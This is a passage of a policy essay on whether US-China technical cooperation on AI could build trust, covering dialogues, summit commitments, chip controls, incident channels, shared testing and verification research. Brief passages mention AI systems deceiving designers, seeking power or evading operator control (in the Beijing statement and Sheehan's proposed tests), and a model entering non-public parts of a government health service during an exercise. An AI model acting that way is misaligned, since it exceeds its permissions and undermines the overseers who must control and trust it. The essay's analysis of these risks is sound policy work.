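University researchers can work together without the agreement, so their joint papers are a better measure of everyday contact. American scientists publish with colleagues in China more often than with those in any other country. Papers with authors in both countries peaked at about 62,900 in 2020 and fell 7% to about 58,500 in 2022, according to the US National Science Foundation.

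Politics probably explains part of the fall. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) found that after the National Institutes of Health (NIH) began investigating researchers' undisclosed ties to China in 2018, American life scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues became less productive than similar scientists who had worked with colleagues in other countries. But China also closed its borders during the pandemic, which stopped most visits, and the raw totals don't show how much of the fall each caused.

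Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2023) found that the number of AI publications with authors in both the United States and China roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021. The total was about 2.5 times that of the next most productive pair, Britain and China. Growth from 2020 to 2021 was only 2.1%, the slowest of the period.

Knight (2025), in *Wired*, looked at papers accepted by NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences. Papers with authors at both American and Chinese institutions made up 134 of 4,497 (3.0%) in 2024 and 141 of 5,290 (2.7%) in 2025. Knight used an AI program to read the authors' affiliations, so the counts may be slightly off.

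AlShebli, Memon and colleagues (2024) found that American and Chinese AI researchers produce more influential work when they collaborate than when they do not. A selection effect complicates this result, as it does for the river treaties, because strong researchers find it easier to attract partners abroad.

These collaborations have outlasted several rounds of sanctions, so they too are on the lowest rung. They give officials no channel, because two people who improve an image-recognition program together have no reason to pass messages between ministries, and most would be alarmed if asked to.

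### Unofficial dialogues

Track two meetings on AI are closer to Pugwash. The best known are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior scientists from China, North America and Europe. Their conveners have included Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Bengio and Yao have both won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

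The participants publish a statement after each meeting:

| Meeting | What the participants agreed |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Countries should coordinate research on AI safety and its governance. |
| Beijing, March 2024 | AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their designers about what they can do. |
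| Venice, September 2024 | AI safety is a global public good, and states should prepare together for emergencies and develop ways to verify each other's claims. |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Developers should have to show that their systems are safe before deployment, and countries should agree on limits that they can verify. |

Agreement at these meetings is easier to reach than it sounds, because the organizers invite people who already worry about the dangers of AI. The Beijing statement shows that prominent Chinese scientists share those worries, but it is weaker evidence that the Chinese government or the engineers who build most Chinese models do.

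Other dialogues involve people closer to power. The Brookings Institution, an American research group, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have discussed military uses of AI since 2019. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, founded the Tsinghua centre. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes a meeting of experts at Brookings in October 2026 on how the two governments could run their own AI talks. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023. The White House knew about those meetings.

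The dialogues have continued through the dispute over chips. It is harder to establish whether they have given either government a working channel of communication. Several participants advise officials and could pass ideas to them, but nobody has published a case in which a message sent through a dialogue changed a decision. There was similarly little evidence of Pugwash's influence for decades, until the Soviet archives opened, and Chinese archives may not open soon.

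### Reports with authors from both countries

Scientists from both countries also contribute to joint assessments of AI. The largest is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England that American and Chinese officials both attended. Bengio chairs it. About a hundred experts wrote the first full edition, published in January 2025. A panel nominated by some 30 governments, including the American and Chinese ones, advised them. The experts review evidence on what AI systems can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work, but make no policy recommendations.

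*Time* magazine reported that China backed the second edition, published in February 2026, but the United States declined to. The scientific work continued without American government support, much as the World Health Organization kept operating after the United States withdrew.

The Singapore Consensus sets out priorities for AI safety research. It came out of a meeting in Singapore in April 2025 of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It divides the research into three areas: assessing a system's risks, building it to be trustworthy, and controlling it after deployment. It also identifies work that competitors could share because each would benefit if the other's systems were safer. Singapore could host the meeting because it has good relations with both governments. The World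 Health Organization acted as a similar go-between in the polio trials.

The two countries' government testing bodies have no shared forum. In November 2024 the United States and nine other members launched a network of public AI safety institutes, whose members have since tested models together. China is not a member and set up its own equivalent of these institutes in February 2025.

### From Geneva to Washington

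Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two governments did not hold a second round while Biden was president.

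When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to both governments' accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had already made this commitment, and an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it in May, so China was the one that changed its position. The Brookings and Tsinghua participants had discussed nuclear risks from AI for years and may have made the idea familiar in Beijing, but, as with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, officials were also making the same argument directly.

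The sentence is a weak signal in Kydd's sense because nobody can check it, so a government that planned to let a computer launch missiles could have accepted it just as readily.

Under Donald Trump, the talks resumed as part of trade diplomacy. On 20 September 2026, economic officials meeting in New York discussed a communication channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the discussion as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led their delegations.

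Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments published lists of what the leaders had agreed. The countries would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows the American and Chinese texts side by side. They are almost identical, and the main difference is that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI of any kind. The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

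The dialogue is closer to the American idea of AI diplomacy than to the Chinese one. China has preferred broad talks under the United Nations that cover ethics and development, and it recently founded its own international AI organisation. At a press conference on 28 September, a reporter asked whether Beijing was changing its position by accepting a two-country arrangement limited to safety and warnings. According to Sputnik, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should remain the main channel and that China was also willing to talk to the United States. According to Xinhua's Japanese service, he also said that AI talks were part of building a stable relationship between the two countries. If Chinese officials see the talks that way, the talks are a result of better relations and would be among the first things to suffer if relations worsened.

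### What is in writing, and what officials have said

Officials described further plans before and after the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. On 10 November, Bessent said in prepared remarks that the two sides would share methods for testing AI models and be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

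After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations and that a human should always be involved, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for cooperation against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention weapons. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the military understanding would work.

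Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. He also rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

| Commitment | Form it takes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (2024) | Matching sentences in each government's own account | How either side could check |
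| Regular AI dialogue (September 2026) | Both governments' lists of summit results | Who attends, and on what agenda |
| Channel for AI incidents (September 2026) | The same lists | What counts as an incident, who answers, and what follows |
| Military memorandum on crisis communication (September 2026) | A stated intention to sign | The text, and whether it covers AI |
| Sharing methods for testing models (November 2026) | Bessent's prepared remarks | Which methods, and whether China agrees |
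| Human involvement in major military action (November 2026) | Bessent's television interview | Whether China accepts this description, and what "major" means |

The dialogue was due to meet again in November. Neither Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting nor the report of Bessent's interview mentions a session. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The incident channel is the only one of these commitments designed to create a working link between officials, the second rung of the ladder. So far it exists only on paper. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). An established line can also go unanswered, as when China's defence minister declined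 a call from the American defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

Most of these arrangements are diplomacy about AI rather than scientific cooperation, because they don't require American and Chinese scientists to work together. Sharing test methods would be an exception, but the only evidence for it is one official's statement. The two governments therefore have no confirmed joint scientific work on AI.

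### Chips and copied models

The rivalry over AI is much better documented than the cooperation because it takes the form of binding rules. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and it has tightened and loosened these limits several times. Bessent said in November 2026 that the best chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them while China tried to build its own chips.

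Chinese companies could still rent better chips in other countries' data centres. A new American rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The Commerce Department announced the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on the 19th, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new curbs as a test of how much strain the improved relations can withstand.

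China's objections to the limits have changed little in four years. When the first rules came out in 2022, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its technological dominance. On 16 November 2026, when a reporter asked about an American agreement with nine other countries on AI supply chains, Mao replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles around it, according to China News Service.

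The other main dispute is about distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company sends a rival's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing products.

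A White House memo by Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal American AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, The Next Web reported. In talks that July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters (2026). The two governments agree on more of the facts than the accusations of theft suggest. They differ largely over whether a common practice becomes wrong at this scale and against the owner's terms. One American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

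The leaders announced the AI dialogue 17 days after the accusation, and Washington issued the chip rule despite the dialogue. Both governments seem able to keep their AI talks separate from their AI rivalry, as Washington and Moscow have done with the space station, so the survival of the talks is weak evidence that either side has become less suspicious.

### Limits on people and data

Both governments also restrict the ordinary exchanges that scientific cooperation depends on. Since 2020 the United States has refused visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's military. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas, but Trump later softened the threat. Mao Ning, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, called the plan unreasonable and said it used ideology and national security as a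 pretext.

In April 2025 a Justice Department rule began to restrict transfers of Americans' bulk personal data, such as genomes and health records, to China. The same month the NIH closed its controlled-access databases to researchers there. China's 2021 Data Security Law likewise requires companies and universities to pass a security review before they send important data abroad, and an expanded anti-espionage law took effect in 2023. China's government says it supports the free flow of data across borders as long as this does not harm national security, a condition that leaves each country to decide what to withhold.

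Travel is difficult in both directions. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets. Governments are therefore most reluctant to allow travel by the scientists whose contact with foreign colleagues would matter most to them.

Much of the contact between American and Chinese AI researchers takes place within the United States. MacroPolo, an American research group, found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, compared with 37% in the United States. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025.

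## Could joint technical work on AI build trust between the United States and China?

The two governments have agreed to talk about AI but have no confirmed joint research on it, so there is no direct evidence yet on whether such research would make either of them less suspicious. The best available evidence comes from earlier cooperation between rivals on rivers, a synchrotron, Antarctica and epidemics. How far that evidence applies depends on how closely AI resembles those subjects.

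### How AI compares with the earlier fields

| Field | Does each side need the other? | Can a rival observe what happens? | Can safe topics stay apart from military ones? | What does a break cost? | Who holds the knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared rivers | The downstream state does | Yes, at the border | Mostly | Much downstream, little upstream | Government engineers |
| SESAME | Yes, to afford the machine | Yes | Yes | Access to X-rays | Universities |
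| Antarctica | Yes, to keep the rules | Yes, by inspection | Mostly | The freeze on claims | National research programmes |
| Disease | Yes, for early warning | Partly | Poorly, since the same laboratories can make weapons | Slower warnings | Health agencies and drug companies |
| AI | Only for protection from accidents and theft | Buildings yes, activity no | Poorly | Little so far | Mostly companies |

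Either country can build advanced AI alone, whereas neither the United States nor Russia could run the space station alone. But each needs the other's help to protect itself, because a model that malfunctions or is stolen by criminals in one country can do damage in the other. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Bessent promised a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Cooperation on AI most resembles cooperation on disease, in that each government would gain from the other's warnings but has reasons to delay its own.

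AI is much harder to observe than a river, where a gauge at the border shows the downstream state how much water it is getting. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a system to break into computer networks. Inspectors in Antarctica can likewise see satellite dishes but cannot tell what they are used for, and the Soviet Union hid a germ-weapons programme behind a civilian drug company.

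The usual advice is to separate safe topics from military ones. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, the Chinese centre that holds the AI dialogue with Brookings, recommend that the two countries limit themselves to deepening existing principles on military questions and seek practical cooperation in civilian fields. Water officials can separate the two because a river gauge has no military use. This is harder with AI, because a model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix also finds flaws an army could attack.

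An AI project would also be easy to abandon, as China's sharing of flood data with India was. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says the Chinese side seemed to treat the 2024 talks in Geneva as a "cooperation pillar" of the wider relationship, as it had treated talks on climate change. The comparison is worrying because China suspended the climate talks in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan.

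Finally, companies hold most of the important knowledge about AI. An Indian water commissioner could order a gauge reading and send it to Pakistan, but an American official who wanted to tell China how a new model had failed would first have to get the details from the company that built it, which would worry about its competitors as well as about China. This makes it harder for a government to keep its promises. But company researchers and managers help decide how to test a model and when to release it, so they have more influence over the subject of their meetings than SESAME's users have over Israeli or Iranian policy.

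### Sharing incident reports

The governments have published no rules for the AI incident channel they promised in September. One outside proposal, Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, describes a voluntary line for events in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse or theft endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. Officials would use it to exchange technical facts, not to assign blame, trade intelligence or discuss attacks that one state had clearly made on the other. Civilian agencies would run it, partly because military lines are more exposed to politics and partly because the existing defence telephone link needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call.

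In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren also propose regular meetings at which the two sides would agree on definitions, exchange routine information and review incidents afterwards. They model these meetings on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which has given American and Chinese officers a regular place to discuss dangerous encounters at sea since 1998. But China cancelled meetings under that agreement too after Pelosi's visit.

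The governments would also need to agree on what to report. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that no working criteria exist for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. In a recent case, EconoTimes reported, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Nobody was in danger, so Elmgren and Koh's definition would probably exclude the event, but if the service had been Chinese, Beijing might well have taken it for an American intrusion.

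A report that explains how a system failed may help someone make it fail again, and one that explains how the owner noticed may reveal what the owner cannot detect. Officials could reduce these risks by sharing what happened and which systems are affected, but leaving out the method.

The value of an alert depends on how hard it would be to fake. Suppose an American company's AI damages a Chinese power grid, and Chinese officials see a 30% chance that Washington intended it (all figures here are invented). If Washington would send an alert after 80% of accidents and a false one after 40% of deliberate attacks, an alert lowers the officials' estimate only to 18%. If the alert has to include technical records that an attacker could fake just 5% of the time, the estimate falls to 3%.

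Silence also becomes more damaging. In the version with technical records, the estimate rises from 30% to 67% if no alert comes. But Washington might be silent only because the company had not noticed or reported the problem. Elmgren and Koh accept that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries and could cause such confusion, but they would still start work on the channel at once because AI is advancing quickly.

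Joining this channel would be a weak signal of good intentions, since a government can join and never use it. Reporting an embarrassing accident that the other side would not have discovered would be a much stronger signal.

### Common testing methods

Bessent has said that the two sides will share methods for testing models, which could mean anything from exchanging a list of procedures to letting a rival's engineers examine an unreleased model. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) wants the two countries to exchange tests for whether a model can discover new pathogens or evade its human operator's control. If the details prove too sensitive, he would have them discuss broader approaches to testing instead.

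The details of AI tests are often sensitive because a useful test has to draw out the best a model can do, and the techniques for this also improve the model. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This greatly improved results on many tasks, and some developers now build it into their products. A good test of a dangerous skill also gives anyone trying to develop that skill in a model a way to measure progress.

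Bucknall and colleagues distinguish between kinds of testing work. Sharing general software for running tests reveals little, and Britain's AI Safety Institute already publishes its own, Inspect. Testing for false or biased answers requires no military knowledge, but testing a model's ability to mount cyberattacks may require a great deal.

Later proposals are bolder. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Bucknall and colleagues and includes certain risk evaluations among the "areas of mutual interest" that competitors can share at little risk. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) suggests joint evaluations of critical infrastructure, including systems that cross borders. Bucknall and colleagues had warned about almost the same example, because testers may need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate the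 harm AI could do to it, and few governments would show a rival their weaknesses.

Sharing published tools would not demonstrate good intentions, because neither country would be giving anything up. Letting Chinese engineers test an unreleased American model, or American engineers test a Chinese one, would be a more credible signal, but neither government is known to have offered this.

### Research on verifying agreements

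If the two countries agreed to limit how much computing a company may use to train one model, each would need to check that the other complied without seeing its rival's models or military work. Researchers are looking for ways to do this. For example, chips might keep a tamper-proof record of how much they have computed, or inspectors might match the number of chips in a data centre to official shipments.

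Bucknall and colleagues rank verification and protocols as the two easiest areas for rivals to share. Protocols are written standards and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. They reason that verification only confirms a claim already made. Confirming that a model learned from a data set its owner has declared reveals much less than finding out what data it learned from. They compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed aircraft over one another's territory but used only sensors of an agreed resolution.

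Verification still carries risks. Partners designing a chip-based method may need to know the hardware's weaknesses, and inspectors in a data centre may see its security systems. A partner could also hide a flaw that lets it pass the check while cheating. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders who find flaws. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that published research could also guide people who want to evade the checks.

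The Bucknall paper's 22 authors all gave affiliations outside China, and Chinese experts might judge the risks differently. American companies design most of the world's best AI chips, so Beijing could see a monitoring device inside them as an American spying tool. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the American company Nvidia to answer questions about possible "backdoors" in chips it sold in China.

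*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that countries have good reason to collaborate on verification research, because all of them benefit if they adopt the same methods. It notes that the United States and the Soviet Union tested monitoring techniques together in 1988 while still competing to build weapons. The argument is sound for states that intend to comply, but a state that plans to cheat also benefits, because it learns how the monitoring works. Joining the research is therefore weak evidence that a government intends to comply, and may even appeal more to a dishonest one. A government would give strong evidence by allowing the finished instruments into its own data centres.

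### A joint laboratory

The most ambitious proposal is an international laboratory like CERN, where scientists from rival states would work on AI safety with shared computers. Some safety research needs very large models, and few universities can afford the hardware. Bucknall and colleagues note that a shared cluster of chips could also be used to test verification tools, and that partners could see what others were doing on it.

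Shared infrastructure may be one of the harder areas for cooperation, because computers that run safety experiments can run almost anything else. The results of joint work can also spread. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 its staff published a method for training much deeper neural networks, which advanced AI worldwide. A successful shared laboratory would probably advance AI worldwide too, whether or not the partners wanted it to.

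CERN is also a poor model for a joint AI laboratory because its founders had largely settled their military rivalry and physicists could wait for a machine to be built. ITER, the fusion project whose partners include the United States, Russia and China, was nine years behind schedule when Bucknall and colleagues wrote, and private companies seemed likely to overtake it. An AI laboratory that took as long to build would open with obsolete equipment.

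*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a joint AI project led by the United States and its allies, and concludes that inviting adversaries "seems unlikely". It suggests that the project could instead host inspections and exchange information with rivals, as parties to arms control treaties do. The Antarctic Treaty has similar provisions, but this arrangement would leave out the scientific collaboration.

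Beijing could learn more about American intentions from a joint laboratory than Washington could learn about China's. Washington restricts China's access to the best chips, so offering to share them with Chinese scientists would be a real sacrifice. China would gain scarce equipment by joining, so Washington would learn very little from its acceptance. For its membership to mean much, China would have to give up something of its own, such as secrecy about its most advanced models.

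### The case for working together

Part of the case for joint work is that the two countries face a shared danger. McGlynn and Ding (2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents in their original languages and found strong or moderate overlap in several areas. Chinese experts also make proposals similar to American ones. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in AI Safety in China called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommended narrow work on safety evaluation, joint exercises, terminology and incident communication.

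The two governments agree on paper that AI is dangerous, but each seems to fear falling behind more than it fears AI accidents. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how American technology lobbyists helped turn Congress against strict safety rules by arguing that the rules would hand the lead to China. The Chinese government also retreated from stricter proposals, amid arguments that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security.

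*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a large shock could reverse this, as the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to quick cooperation between rivals. That is possible, but Covid-19, also a shared shock, set Washington and Beijing against each other. An AI disaster that began in one of the two countries would probably look more like Covid-19 than like the 2001 attacks, for which a third party was to blame.

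A second premise is that governments should set up a channel before a crisis. Washington and Moscow set theirs up after one, in 1963. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the history of permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States shared the basic idea with the Soviet Union in the 1960s. RAND argues that earlier contact between experts helped make this possible, and that a lack of contact later hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan.

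The comparison covers only a few countries, which differed in other ways besides contact. RAND reports that American officials also feared Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it felt safer doing so. Ding argues in *Keep your enemies safer* that whether such help is feasible depends on features of the technology. The early devices were simple enough for American experts to explain without revealing how a bomb worked, but few AI safety techniques are that easy to separate from the system they protect.

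Channels can also fail because a government chooses not to use them. According to Elmgren and Koh, China did not answer American calls on the hotline after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001. A weaker version of the premise still holds. A channel helps if both governments want to calm a crisis, and a good one has to be built before the crisis begins.

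The third premise, that any serious treaty would need measurement tools that do not yet exist, has the best historical support. Instruments take years to develop and test, and negotiators cannot rely on them until experts on both sides trust them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts research on verification early in its staged plan, alongside exchanges of information between the two countries. Joint measurements at nuclear test sites helped bring the 1974 limit on tests into force, but the monitoring network proposed in 1958 was never built, which shows that tools achieve less without political will.

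### Objections and replies

RAND mainly objects that safety research can make AI more capable. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it more obedient, which is just as useful to a government that wants its model to repeat propaganda. Research on how models work internally has inspired more efficient designs, which would particularly help Chinese companies that lack the best chips. RAND compares this to giving a rival seatbelts and brakes that encourage it to drive faster. It suggests that the United States may be wiser to avoid technical cooperation and discuss risk management and incident reporting instead.

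Sheehan replies that the balance between safety and capability matters, and that Americans should want even their adversaries to use a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. This answers the worry about capability, but only partly answers the worry that safer systems may be used more. If a technique cuts the chance of an accident per use by 25%, total accidents still rise if use grows by more than a third. An army might well expand its use of AI that much once it thought the system reliable. The objection is therefore strongest for techniques that would make weapons dependable, and weak for an agreed definition of an incident.

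Another objection is that a government could use talks to buy time or provide cover while it races ahead, or ask for concessions in return for attending. Elmgren and Koh say that China has sought such concessions in earlier channels. The talks may also be useful for gathering intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who value them for insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, and Chinese officials can presumably use them the same way.

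Talks gain time only if one side slows down while they last, and neither country has promised to. Sheehan would refuse to trade chips for promises on safety and would walk away if China wanted only that trade. The American proposal for an alert system also kept the two subjects separate by leaving out chip controls, according to Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Separating them has a drawback, because a deal that requires neither side to give anything up cannot reassure either of them much.

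The hardest objection to answer is that trust among researchers does not bind leaders, as the two countries' nuclear cooperation illustrates. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that scientific cooperation followed the political opening of the early 1970s. Exchanges between the countries' weapons laboratories ended in the late 1990s amid accusations of Chinese spying. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, describe joint work between Stanford and Chinese agencies from 2014 to 2020 that drew on long-standing relationships between scientists. In 2016 the two governments opened a nuclear security centre near Beijing. Rivalry has since stopped their official work on nuclear security, according to NTI (2026), although experts still met at the centre in July 2026.

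Supporters of joint AI work reply that such contacts keep expertise alive until leaders want it, as the Israeli and Jordanian water officials did. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* argues that research on AI governance has already outlasted a freeze in cooperation between the governments. Sheehan claims a more immediate benefit, that officials in a serious technical discussion can tell whether their counterparts have really thought about a risk. They gain confidence in the other side's understanding, though not in its intentions, because a rival that fully understands a danger may still decide to accept it. Building that confidence is a realistic aim for joint work, and it matters because each government might otherwise assume that the other takes no precautions.

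### Trust, or checks that work without it

Supporters of joint work often want both to persuade each government that the other has good intentions and to build checks that would expose cheating, so that those intentions matter less.

The historical cases support joint work on checking agreements much better than joint work meant to build trust. Antarctic inspections, the Indus treaty's limits on dam design and Horstmann's check of the Soviet polio trials did not depend on friendship between the governments. The 1972 ban on biological weapons lacked checks, and years of friendly work between doctors did not reveal the cheating. The best evidence that trust itself grew between rivals comes from Gorbachev's troop cuts, which no scientific project caused.

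Verification cannot fully replace trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that verification allows even countries that deeply distrust each other to coordinate, but the paper assumes that the major powers already want to. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that they need at least enough trust to agree on mutual checks. As a first step, it suggests that they tell each other where their major AI data centres are and what their most advanced internal systems can do. The second disclosure would be a more convincing sign of good faith if the other side could confirm it.

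Verification also leaves open what happens to a state that cheats. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) distinguishes verification from enforcement, which gives states more to lose by breaking an agreement. A court can rule that India is breaching the Indus treaty, for example, but cannot make it comply. Some promises, such as the 2024 statements on human control of nuclear weapons, may be impossible to check at all. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) considers limits on AI in nuclear systems unlikely because verification would remain daunting even with highly intrusive inspections.

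Joint safety research could still help hold an agreement together without changing what either side thinks of the other. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a 36-month pause in the development of advanced AI. As computing power grows, the trailing country needs less time to catch up, and the pause holds only while that time stays above a threshold. If inspectors also verify that the trailing country does as much safety research as the leader, the threshold falls from 6.9 to 5.4 months. Both countries then have reason to keep the pause until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9, because the research makes continued cooperation safer and so more valuable. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the mechanism relies only on each side's interests and on inspection.

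The United States and China already take part in one system of this kind, a global network that monitors for nuclear explosions. It has more than 330 facilities, including some in each country. The network collects data even though neither government has ratified the treaty it was built for, which both signed in 1996.
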